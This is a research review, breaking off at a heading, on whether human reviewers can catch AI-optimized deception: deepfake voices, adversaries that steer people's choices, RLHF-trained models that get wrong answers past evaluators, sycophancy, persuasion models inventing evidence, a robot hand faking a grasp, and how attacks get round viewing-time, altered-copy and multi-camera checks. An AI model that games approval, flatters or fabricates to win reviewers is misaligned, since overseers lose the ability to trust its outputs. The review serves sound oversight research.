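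Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips and unscripted clips more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7 percent for scripted clips, 76.7 percent for unscripted clips and 83.3 percent for clips that combined scripted and unscripted speech. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers could not separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking, which a reviewer who receives a finished recording cannot do.

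In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to judge whether newsreaders' voices were real or cloned. A light memory task did not generally make them less accurate, and they did better when related news footage played alongside the voice. With so few participants, the study provides little evidence about heavier workloads.

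Gohsen and colleagues review two earlier experiments with more worrying results for investigators. In one, people recognized the clone of a familiar university professor's voice as fake only 37 percent of the time. In the other, listeners identified just 16 percent of the clips that mixed real and synthetic speech, although "partially fake" was one of the three possible answers. Changing one sentence in a real call may therefore be harder to detect than faking the whole call.

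### Listening to a recording or reading its transcript

If a reviewer with the hit and false alarm rates from the 2026 game checked 1,000 recordings, ten of them fake, they would catch about seven of the fakes but also flag about 355 real recordings. Around 98 percent of the flagged recordings would be real. Judging by ear is therefore a poor way to screen recordings when fakes are rare, and reviewers have to confirm the origin of an important recording another way, such as by calling the supposed speaker on a known number.

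Listening is a much better check on the words. The listeners in the 2018 experiment understood altered speech as well as the originals, so a person comparing the recording with its transcript would have noticed the mismatch. This check works best if the reviewer listens before reading the transcript, and without video if the lips may have been altered.

The sound of a voice can also influence listeners, regardless of the words. Lavan and colleagues found that people rated generic synthetic voices as more dominant than human ones (58 against 40 out of 100) and slightly more trustworthy (58 against 54). People gave these ratings before they knew that some of the voices were synthetic, and nobody had optimized the voices to sound dominant or trustworthy.

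Someone who reads only a transcript avoids that influence but loses the evidence in the voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which people were worse at telling fake speeches from real ones with text alone than with sound or video. A machine-made transcript can also contain a normal-looking sentence that no listener would hear. Cleaning up the sound first may not recover the real words. When Schönherr and colleagues compressed their altered recordings as MP3 files, the transcription program no longer transcribed the hidden text correctly, but it did not return the original sentence either.

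## Systems trained to win human choices and approval

An optimizer can learn people's weaknesses from a record of their choices. Some researchers have tried this in order to steer what people choose. Developers do something similar when they train an AI system on people's approval, although they only want better outputs.

### Steering people on purpose

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) recorded people playing a simple game and fitted a small neural network, the surrogate, to predict each player's next move from the game so far. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to push the surrogate towards a chosen behaviour. The adversary learned by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of training steps, which would have been impractical with volunteers. New people recruited online then played against the trained adversary.

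In one game, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and could earn a cent with each choice. An adversary decided in advance which squares would pay on each turn. It was trained to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to give both squares exactly 25 rewards over the whole game. After training on a network fitted to the choices of 484 earlier players, it got 157 new players to pick the target 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from players with no preference. It placed the target's rewards on turns when the player was likely to choose the target, and used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square.

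The adversary needed to train against a surrogate that resembled people. When trained against the network fitted to human players, it reached 76 percent on that network, while a version trained against a standard learning algorithm reached only 58 percent.

Another game tested self-control. Players had to press the space bar for a common signal, such as an orange circle, and hold back for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare signal appeared in one trial in ten. The adversary could change only its timing and received no information about the individual player. The 139 new players made 11.7 errors on average over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the rare signals came at random. The adversary placed more of the rare signals towards the end, when people were more careless, but spread them out enough that players could not just stay alert for a short stretch. The effect is small, but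 it shows a system can learn to time rare events for when people are likely to make mistakes.

The last game was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, the player received 20 units of money and could give any part of it to the adversary. The researchers tripled that amount, and the adversary chose how much to pay back. They trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible and another to equalize the two sides' earnings, then tested them on 209 and 155 people, respectively. The selfish version earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random, and the fair version left a significantly smaller gap in earnings. The selfish version repaid generously at first, which encouraged people to invest, then cut its repayments sharply and kept everything in the last round.

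Participants in these games saw every face, shape and repayment correctly, so looking more carefully would not have helped. In the games with squares and money, the adversary controlled the evidence, and it was sensible to prefer a square that seemed to pay more often. But the players had only cents at stake and no other information about the squares, so the 70 percent figure is weak evidence of how far anyone could steer a decision that people care about.

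*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) used a similar method on a task closer to oversight. People judged, for example, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a comment was toxic. Participants saw an AI recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each fact or word contributed to it. For each task, the researchers took 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 people and fitted a model of how people used this advice. The model predicted only 65 to 79 percent of decisions correctly.

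The model was accurate enough to steer people. Li and Yin used its gradients to rewrite the explanations while leaving the recommendations unchanged. In the reoffending task, they aimed to make people expect Black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to. Across the tasks, new participants who saw the altered explanations made less fair decisions than those who saw standard ones, and they generally noticed nothing wrong. When Li and Yin optimized the explanations for good decisions instead, people did better in most of the tasks. Steering a reviewer may therefore require only about a thousand recorded decisions and control over the explanations the reviewer reads.

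### Pictures optimized for AI judges

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) studied which pictures sway AI agents that shop, book hotels or screen job candidates for someone, and then tested the same pictures on people. It did not fit a model of people. The search started with 400 images of products, houses, hotels and computer-generated job candidates. In each round, an AI model judged versions of a picture and commented on how to improve them. Another model turned the comments into editing instructions, and an image generator carried them out. The written comments guided the search in place of a gradient, so the method did not need access to the judge's parameters.

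These edits are easy to see, unlike small perturbations. Houses gained sunset light and better lawns, hotel rooms gained plants and velvet chairs, and candidates gained suits, smiles and office backgrounds. The researchers instructed the image generator to keep the house, room, product or person the same. To check this, they asked volunteers to match the originals with the optimized versions. Two volunteers judged each of the 400 pairs, and both were wrong on only 11.

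In the main human experiment, 64 people each made 30 choices between two pictures. The table shows how often they chose each kind of picture, for each of the three search methods tested. The middle column covers pictures that the image generator made more appealing in one step, without any search.

| Search method | Original | One edit, no search | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | 30% | 62% | 62% |
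| VisualFeedbackDescent | 30% | 56% | 68% |
| Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization | 29% | 59% | 66% |

The optimized pictures won about twice as often as the originals, but most of that gain came from the single edit. Further searching added 13 percentage points with one method, nothing with another, and 7.5 points with a third, though this last gain narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

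Another 50 people compared the optimized pictures from the three methods with each other. Nine AI models chose the VisualTextGrad pictures only 13 to 31 percent of the time, while people chose them 51 percent of the time and had no significant preference among the methods. People shared the AI judges' broad idea of an attractive picture but did not favor the finer improvements that the AI judges rewarded.

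The effect was largest for job candidates. People chose the original portraits 14 to 19 percent of the time and the optimized ones 68 to 73 percent. A suit and a smile evidently change how people judge a stranger, but this does not show that a faint perturbation could.

It is debatable whether the people who chose these pictures made a mistake. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some edits add real value, such as better furniture in a hotel room. Preferring a house with a pool is sensible if the pool exists, but if it was added by the edit, the person has seen the picture correctly and drawn a false conclusion about the house. The experiment measured how much the edits changed people's choices, without separating choices made for good reasons from those made for bad ones.

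The researchers tested a possible remedy on the remaining 40 of the 154 participants. They asked an image generator to even out irrelevant differences between the two pictures, such as lighting and background, before anyone compared them. After three passes, people chose the optimized picture 50 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 66 to 83 percent without this step. The step worked partly by making the original picture more like the optimized one, so it would be a poor choice for a reviewer who needs to see what a picture looked like before it was altered.

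### How selection finds errors nobody intended

Dezfouli and colleagues set out to steer people, which is not the purpose of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. In RLHF, the developer fits a reward model that predicts the raters' judgements, and an algorithm then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly with that model. The reward model is a surrogate for the raters, and if it has learned any of their errors, the training can exploit them.

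This can happen even if no person or program intends to mislead anyone. Suppose that the score $S$ of an output is its true quality $Q$ plus a judging error $E$:

$$S = Q + E.$$

Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with means of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} \approx 1.12$. The highest of 1,000 scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.6. Error causes a fifth of the variance in scores (0.25 out of 1.25), so on average it also makes up a fifth of the winning output's score, or about 0.7.

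| Outputs to choose from | Winner's score | True quality | Judging error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

These reviewers overrate outputs as often as they underrate them, but when they pick the highest-rated of 1,000 outputs, they have overrated it about 95 percent of the time. Selection still works well here, since the chosen output's true quality averages 2.9, close to the 3.24 that perfect judges would achieve.

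The result is much worse if errors have heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose that one output in 1,000 falls into a blind spot that adds 6 to its score. The standard deviation of the judging errors rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. But if a batch of 1,000 contains one such output, that output wins about 98 percent of the time, though its true quality is only about average. A test with batches of ten outputs would usually miss the problem, because 99 percent of those batches would contain no such output. Reviewers who judge almost every output accurately can therefore still be unreliable when a system searches many outputs for the one they score highest.

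Repeated feedback can help or hurt, depending on what causes the errors. If the errors are random lapses, asking four people about each output and averaging their scores halves the standard deviation of the error. The error in the best of 1,000 outputs then falls from about 0.7 to 0.2. Correlated errors do not average out in this way. If every reviewer overrates long answers, for example, the average score for those answers will also be too high.

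A shared error can also accumulate over many rounds of training. Suppose each round produces ten variations on the last winner and keeps the one with the highest score. If the traits that reviewers overrate carry over to the next round, each round adds about 1.4 to true quality and 0.3 to error. But quality often has a ceiling, since an answer can be at most fully correct. Once all the variations are equally good, their scores differ only because of error, and each round adds about 0.8 to error. The score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the score would see no sign that quality has stopped improving.

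### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

The best-known example of such an error dates from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were developing this kind of training. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp an object. People watched short video clips of its movements and picked the better ones. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it looked as if it was grasping the object but was not touching it.

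This was an error of perception. A single camera angle gives little information about depth, so other people watching the same clips would probably have made the same mistake. Some movements happened to look like a grasp, people preferred them, and training made them more frequent, which required no knowledge of human vision. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

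The case shows that training a system to win human approval can lead it to a blind spot in human perception without any plan to find one. But the researchers noticed the problem, and a single example from a simple simulation can't show how common such errors are.

### Wrong answers that evaluators accepted

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects people's accuracy in judging a model's output. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF without telling the evaluators which version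 they were judging.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of earlier judgements on this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models hardly improved at the tasks. The first column of results shows the evaluators' miss rate on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. In one setting, the evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They put in at least as much effort with the trained models, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the trained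 model's programs.

The programming task shows how this can happen. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. Wen and colleagues imitated this habit by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, some of the model's faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's faulty code was also harder to read, which made evaluators rely more on their tests. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for its wrong answers.

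These are errors of reasoning and knowledge. The evaluators could see every word of the answers and code, but they either lacked the time to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or did not think of the test that would have exposed a fault.

However, the experiment's training had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, which did not contain enough information to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

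Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with general chatbot preferences. They supplied the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model write out its reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, while it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though it did not get worse as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. By their account, the original researchers had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators often lack the time to read long sources.

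The selection model helps to reconcile these results. When a model cannot find the right answer, its arguments differ mainly in how convincing they sound, so selection acts almost entirely on reviewers' errors in judgment. Once the model has the passage, it can improve by being right, which training also rewards. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary chatbot training, but it shows that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained under those conditions. Similar conditions could arise on problems too hard for the model to solve and for reviewers to check.

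### Flattery and invention in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the human part of that experiment with a newer model, so the more recent evidence is less direct. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval has led real products to mislead people, but they attribute this to feedback from users rather than from paid evaluators. Users rate answers to their own questions, so they may reward an answer for pleasing them.

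Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of the truth, fits this explanation. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. The paper also describes an earlier analysis of human preference data from Anthropic, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a small preference of this kind can grow. A reward model fitted to such data gives higher scores to agreement, and training a language model to maximize those scores makes it agree more, including with false statements.

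A person who prefers an answer that repeats their own mistake has read the answer correctly but does not know it is wrong. A second reviewer who knows the subject could catch this error, but a second person watching the robot hand would have needed a different camera angle.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured other kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80 percent of responses received the evaluators' top rating, an increase of 48 percent over the baseline. In a test about products for sale, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true statements chosen to give a false impression. These results are evidence that ratings and misleading language can rise together, but they do not measure how many readers came to believe something false.

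In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to change a listener's mind. The models played the prosecutor in cases from London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913 and had three turns to persuade a juror, also a language model, to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims that had no basis in it. The juror gave its belief in conviction as a number between 0 and 1, and the prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that number.

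With a sceptical juror whose belief started at 0.1, training raised the average gain in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. After training, the smaller model used false information in nearly every case against the sceptical juror and in 73 percent of cases against a neutral one. Scepticism alone gave little protection, and may have encouraged invention by making honest arguments less effective. The trained models also invented more claims in separate tests about house sales and nutrition advice.

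Wei, Desai and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell that their claims were false, by asking versions from different stages of training to check individual claims against the evidence. Later versions were worse at recognizing that the same invented claims were false. Some of the false claims therefore probably came from a failure to keep track of the evidence, which doesn't require the model to represent them as lies. Safeguards that look only for signs of deliberate deception would miss these claims. However, the inventions became more obvious as training went on, at least to a model that was given the evidence and asked about them directly. A human reviewer with the evidence list might also catch many of them.

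It is unclear how far these results apply to people. Language models played the juror and counted the false claims, and the successful tactics may have exploited quirks of the juror model. The AI judges in the experiment by Cherep and colleagues had strong preferences between pictures that people rated about equally. Tactics optimized against an artificial juror could similarly fail to work on people.

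The models also did not need to be dishonest to earn the reward. Logical arguments and several other acceptable tactics were also associated with larger changes in belief, but a reward based only on belief did not distinguish them from invented claims. Adding penalties for misleading tactics, along with guidance on acceptable ones, gave a better balance between persuasion and honesty. Training the models to detect false claims did not reliably make them more honest.

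### Whether approval would reveal small perceptual biases

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people's beliefs, reasoning, preferences or diligence. The robot hand is the only case here in which training on approval produced behavior that people misperceived. One reason may be that most of the research concerns text, which readers usually see correctly. Systems that generate images or video are more likely to produce outputs that people misperceive, because small changes to an image or video can affect how people see it.

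A large error like the one with the robot hand would be easy to find, since it could decide almost every comparison in which it appeared, but small biases are harder to detect. Veerabadran and colleagues found that their weakest perturbations shifted choices by two percentage points. About 2,500 comparisons can reveal a shift of that size, but their pairs were versions of the same photograph. If two outputs also differ in quality by as much as in the selection model above, and random judging error is as large as assumed there, the same bias leads people to choose the output it favors only about 50.9 percent of the time, and detecting it takes about 12,500 comparisons.

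A large company could collect that many, but the system would gain very little from finding the bias as long as better pictures still earned far more approval. The incentive to find it would grow once the pictures were about equally good and small biases began to affect which one people preferred. An experiment could test this by training an image generator on human choices for many rounds and checking along the way whether people described its pictures less accurately as their approval rose. None of the studies described here has done this.

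## Changing how material is shown and how long it is examined

People mistakenly thought OpenAI's simulated robot hand was grasping its object because they saw it from only one camera angle. A developer who discovers such an error can change how reviewers see the material, for example by giving them more time, an altered copy or a second camera. The change protects reviewers until optimization produces material that misleads them despite it.

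### Looking for longer

Someone who sees a picture for a fraction of a second can't look closely at a suspicious detail or reconsider a first impression. More time should help when the evidence of a problem is visible but takes time to find.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) measured the effect of viewing time by randomly varying how long people saw each picture. For each viewing time, the table shows the share of AI-generated images that people identified less often than they would have by guessing, and how long it would take to view 1,000 images.

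| Viewing time | Images identified less often than by guessing | Time to view 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 43% | 17 minutes |
| 5 seconds | 30% | 1.4 hours |
| 10 seconds | 25% | 2.8 hours |
| 20 seconds | 17% | 5.6 hours |
| Unlimited | 17% | Depends on the viewer |

Half of the improvement came within the first five seconds, and none came after 20 seconds. When viewing time went from one second to unlimited, people improved most at spotting functional faults, such as objects that could not work as shown, with a gain of 18 percent compared with 11 percent for anatomical and stylistic faults. A distorted hand may look wrong at a glance, but a viewer has to trace a bag's strap to see that it leads nowhere.

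Longer viewing times add more work for reviewers than for an attacker. Suppose an attacker generates images like these and keeps the ones that most people accept. The attacker needs about 2.3 attempts per success if viewers have one second per image, and 5.9 if they have 20 seconds. The attacker's work grows about 2.5 times, which software can easily handle, while the reviewers' time per image grows twentyfold. A system could also cancel out the extra time by producing more material. A reviewer with ten minutes has three seconds per line for a 200-line program, but only 0.3 seconds per line for a 2,000-line one.

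Elsayed and colleagues suspected that feedback in the brain helps people resist perturbations when they have more time to look. The visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones. A few cat-like edges in a picture of a dog might change the brain's first rough guess, but they would matter less once the brain had used feedback to compare them with the rest of the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues cite several studies in which networks became more robust when researchers added connections within a layer or from later layers back to earlier ones.

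However, people with unlimited time can also move their eyes and think about what they see, so feedback may not be the main reason they resisted the 2018 pictures. In the brain recordings by Xie and colleagues, feedback seemed to start contributing about 110 milliseconds after a picture appeared. A reviewer who looks for a full second already has that benefit, so the improvement between 1 and 20 seconds probably comes from eye movements and deliberate checking.

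Neither feedback nor extra time removes every error. The image changes that Gaziv and colleagues made with robust models disrupted people's answers about as much after 800 milliseconds of viewing as after 100. If feedback corrected such errors, longer viewing should have reduced the disruption. People showed the slight bias in choosing between paired pictures even with no time limit, and the checker shadow illusion persists however long they look.

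Longer viewing may also fail to correct errors on borderline images. In an appendix, Elsayed and colleagues show a photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog. After a perturbation towards "dog", it looked more dog-like even on long inspection, and the researchers judged that a change of 8 brightness levels was enough for this. They did not use this picture in the experiment, and typical pictures did not fool unhurried viewers. But an optimizer that could choose its starting images might select ones like this.

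Reviewers who look again only when they notice themselves hesitating may recheck the pictures where an attack is failing and miss those where it succeeds. In the 2018 experiment, people took longer on average over adversarial pictures when the correct answer was available, although only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. When both answers were wrong, the pattern reversed, and people answered fastest in the spider and snake group, where the perturbations biased them most. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that a perturbation lowers confidence when it competes with a visible true object and raises it when there is no such object.

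### Altered copies of the same material

Reviewers can also look at a resized, blurred, cropped or rotated copy. Blurring or shrinking an image can erase a perturbation made of very fine detail. For example, a perturbation might make neighbouring pixels alternately 8 levels brighter and 8 levels darker, like a tiny checkerboard. If software halves the image's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels, these changes cancel out. A perturbation that brightens a whole ear-shaped patch by 8 levels would survive almost intact.

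Rotating or shifting a picture moves the objects and the perturbation together across the network's input grid, without changing their positions relative to each other. A network may depend on exact pixel positions, so a small shift can be enough to restore the right answer. This is a weaker change than in the 2018 control pictures, where the perturbation was turned upside down and no longer fit the objects shown.

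Re-recording an adversarial image does not reliably remove its effect. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier work by Kurakin and colleagues in which some adversarial images still fooled networks after someone photographed them, despite the effects of the lighting and the camera.

An attacker who expects altered copies can include them in the optimization:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(X+\delta))\big].$$

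Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $t$ is a randomly chosen change, such as a rotation followed by a blur. At each step, the software applies a sample of these changes, computes a gradient through each and averages the results. Suppose one pattern raises the network's score for the target class by 10 points on the original picture but has no effect on four altered copies. Another raises the score by 4 points on all five. An attacker who considers only the original will choose the first pattern, but its average over all five pictures is only 2 points, so averaging favours the second.

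Anish Athalye used this approach in 2017 to make a picture of a cat that a network labelled as a computer even after geometric changes. The next year, Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used averaging to break published defences that randomly altered images before classifying them. Those defences had looked strong mainly because their designers tested them against attacks that didn't account for the alterations. Carlini, a computer security researcher, later presented the field's history to AI alignment researchers as a cautionary tale in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

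Averaging restricts the attacker, because a perturbation that has to survive many changes can't rely on fine detail. Elsayed and colleagues observed that such attacks sometimes look more meaningful to people. Athalye's altered cat had computer-like features, and a patch that other researchers had optimized to make networks output "toaster" from many viewpoints looked somewhat like a toaster.

A larger or more meaningful change is easier for a reviewer to notice. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people did poorly at detecting small perturbations, but they identified most images altered by 4 levels or more and over 80 percent of those altered by 8. However, an attack that still works after many changes in how the material is shown may come closer to altering what people see. The evidence for this is modest so far. Zhou and Firestone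 showed people altered 3D objects from Athalye's work on changing viewpoints, and people agreed with the network about them only somewhat more often than chance.

The case for showing altered copies is weaker for people than for networks, because a person's view of a picture already varies with distance, angle and eye movements. Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations that had to survive random rotations, sizes and shifts, and these still biased people. When Elsayed and colleagues removed their blurring layer for the cat picture in the appendix, they thought the result looked less like a dog. Mild resizing or blurring would therefore probably preserve much of the effect on people.

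Neither these teams nor Gaziv and colleagues compared people's answers to a perturbed picture with their answers to an altered copy of it, so their experiments can't show how much protection a copy would give. A useful test would show perturbed pictures to one group and blurred or rotated copies to another. That result would apply only to an attacker who had not prepared for the defence, so the researchers would also have to optimize new perturbations with the alteration included and test those.

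Altered copies more clearly help with errors that depend on scale, orientation or surroundings. Showing a picture at full size and as a thumbnail can reveal both images in a hybrid image, and turning a visual anagram reveals its second object. Cutting the two tiles out of the checker-shadow picture removes the surroundings that make them look different. But an altered copy can hide a problem, since blurring makes small print unreadable and cropping can remove the one object that shows something is wrong.

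Reviewers are therefore safer comparing a processed copy with the original than replacing the original with it. If the two seem to show different things, the reviewer has a reason to investigate, even without knowing which is right. The same applies to sound. Compressing an altered recording can remove the hidden text from its transcript without restoring the real sentence, but a reviewer who compared the transcripts before and after compression would still see that something was wrong.

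### Second cameras and other measurements

A second camera adds information that no processing of the first camera's picture can recover. A side view of the robot hand would have shown the gap between its fingers and the object.

The position of the second camera matters because the system can adapt to it during training. Suppose a false grasp looks right from 10 percent of possible camera positions. If the developer adds one fixed camera, the system may learn a pose that looks right from both. If the developer chooses two positions independently at random for each clip, the false grasp will look right from both only 1 percent of the time. A real grasp looks right from most positions, so the system earns more approval by grasping the object than by posing. Averaging over views helps an attacker defeat a network's defences, but here it helps the developer, because an object that looks firmly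 held from every side is usually firmly held.

*Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (2026) tested extra views on software for event cameras, which record the moments when pixels get brighter or darker instead of whole frames. Its attacks changed the timing of these events but left one program's summary of them exactly the same. Summaries made on randomized schedules exposed about 97.5 percent of the attacks. But attacks re-optimized to leave several known summaries unchanged still succeeded nearly every time against one type of network.

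Views can fail to reveal an attack if the attacker knows them in advance. Suppose an attacker can adjust 100 timings, and each summary consists of 20 sums of those timings. Keeping a sum fixed removes at most one degree of freedom, so the attacker still has at least 80 with one summary and at least 40 with three. Choosing the summaries at random helps because the attacker doesn't know which sums to keep fixed. These results concern software, and people may be slower than software to notice a discrepancy between two views.

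A system that can act on the world may also change what cameras record. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond by choosing actions that people will approve of when they see the predicted camera footage. The system could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. More cameras and sensors and closer attention would expose crude tricks, but a system with a powerful enough search could look for actions that pass those checks too.

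Other measurements help most when they fail for different reasons than human vision does. The camera angle would not affect a pressure sensor in the robot's fingers. Counting the items in a shopping cart would have exposed the item that an agent's log wrongly listed. Object-detection software found the giant toothbrushes that people overlooked.

A text description by an image-recognition model would be a poor check on perturbed images. Small perturbations affect these models far more than people, so a reviewer who trusted the description over their own eyes would be more easily misled. A description written by someone who was present, or a record of how the image was made, does not have this weakness.

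Developers also have to decide whether to include a measurement in the system's reward. If they include it, training can improve the system's real performance on it but may also teach the system to falsify it. If they leave it out, the system has no direct incentive to falsify it and they can still use it as a check, but the system can't learn from it.

Displays can also show reviewers exactly what the machine will process, so that the person and the software are judging the same material.

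### Whether careful reasoning protects people

A reviewer has to suspect a problem before asking for another view or measurement. In an online discussion in 2018, Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, questioned how far people can rely on their own judgement to do this. Machine learning systems often fail on adversarial or unfamiliar inputs, and Wei Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. People might behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, and badly all around it. Even an AI system whose goal was to help people might take them outside that region, for example by presenting a wrong but extremely persuasive argument.

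The set of situations that people judge sensibly could be tiny even though people cope well with everyday life. Suppose a situation has 1,000 independent features, and people judge it sensibly only if each feature falls within the familiar 99 percent of its range. Only about one in 23,000 of all possible situations would qualify ($0.99^{1000}$ is about 0.00004). This would matter little as long as people met only familiar situations, but an optimizer could search the unfamiliar ones.

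Rohin Shah, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seems. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgements to go badly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but thought that their ability to reason explicitly and know the limits of their knowledge should help them detect something like an adversarial example. He added that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in, whereas neural networks fail on inputs very close to their training data.

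Wei Dai replied that explicit reasoning is often wrong in the short or medium term, and that persuasive false arguments may be its adversarial examples. People have some protection because they feel confused when intuition and reasoning disagree. This protection can fail when both are wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they want to believe, or when one is so confident that it overrides the other. Wei Dai thought it might often work against other people but would probably fail against stronger optimization. Shah agreed on balance that such arguments probably exist, though he found the case less clear than for neural networks.

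Another participant, who was working on making AI systems try to do what their operators want, accepted that some inputs make people behave badly but argued that the available remedies are quite different from those for software vulnerabilities. The participant did not list the differences, but one is that a developer can attack a network millions of times and adjust its parameters after every failure, which nobody can do with a person. Another is that a person can postpone a decision, ask for a measurement or refuse to answer, while an ordinary classifier has to choose a label.

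Experiments give mixed evidence on whether more time helps reviewers. People who spent longer on AI-written code fixed more silent defects, but those who missed a defect felt almost as confident as those who fixed it, so they had little reason to keep checking. In a reading task by Wen and colleagues, evaluators used all their time and still often accepted wrong answers. Reasoning seems to help most when it leads to a check that doesn't depend on the misleading evidence. For example, someone who understands the checker shadow illusion still sees two different greys, but can measure them to confirm that they match.

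No instrument can check a value judgement in this way. One participant in the discussion asked how a person's values could be mistaken, since they seem to be the standard for judging mistakes. Wei Dai answered that values may become close to random in very unfamiliar situations, and that it would be wrong to treat those responses as what the person really wants. An optimizer has an easier task than a defender, because it can measure whether a person's behaviour has changed, while the defender has to work out whether the change came from manipulation or from useful information.

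## Combining reviewers, planted tests and AI assistance

When one reviewer has no reason to look twice, a colleague might still notice the problem. This is less likely if the two tend to miss the same cases.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of problems, and a problem gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss 1 percent. If the misses have a correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and each reviewer has the same miss rate $m$, then

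$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they both miss the same case with probability $0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.09$, or 3.7 percent. If their errors are identical, that probability is 10 percent, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make correlated errors, because some problems are harder to see than others. Suppose that one problem in ten is hard, and that each reviewer independently misses 59 percent of the hard problems and 4.6 percent of the rest. Each then misses about 10 percent of all problems, and both miss the same 3.7 percent, as they would if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. But a system that produced only hard problems would get 59 percent of them past one reviewer and 35 percent past two.

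Selection can make reviewers' errors more alike. Suppose that one problem in 1,000 falls into a perceptual blind spot that all reviewers share, and that each reviewer independently misses 10 percent of the rest. The table shows what happens to a million problems when every reviewer must approve an output.

| Reviewers | Problems that get through | Share of these in the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,900 | 1% |
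| 2 | 10,990 | 9% |
| 3 | 1,999 | 50% |
| 4 | 1,100 | 91% |

The first three reviewers remove many problems, but a growing share of those that remain are ones no reviewer can see. If a developer trains a system on the outputs that all four reviewers approved, most of the harmful examples it learns from will come from this shared blind spot. As the system produces more of them, adding a fifth or sixth reviewer won't help. We don't know how common such blind spots are, though in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, pairs of people usually agreed about the generated pictures.

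### Two radiologists and one mammogram

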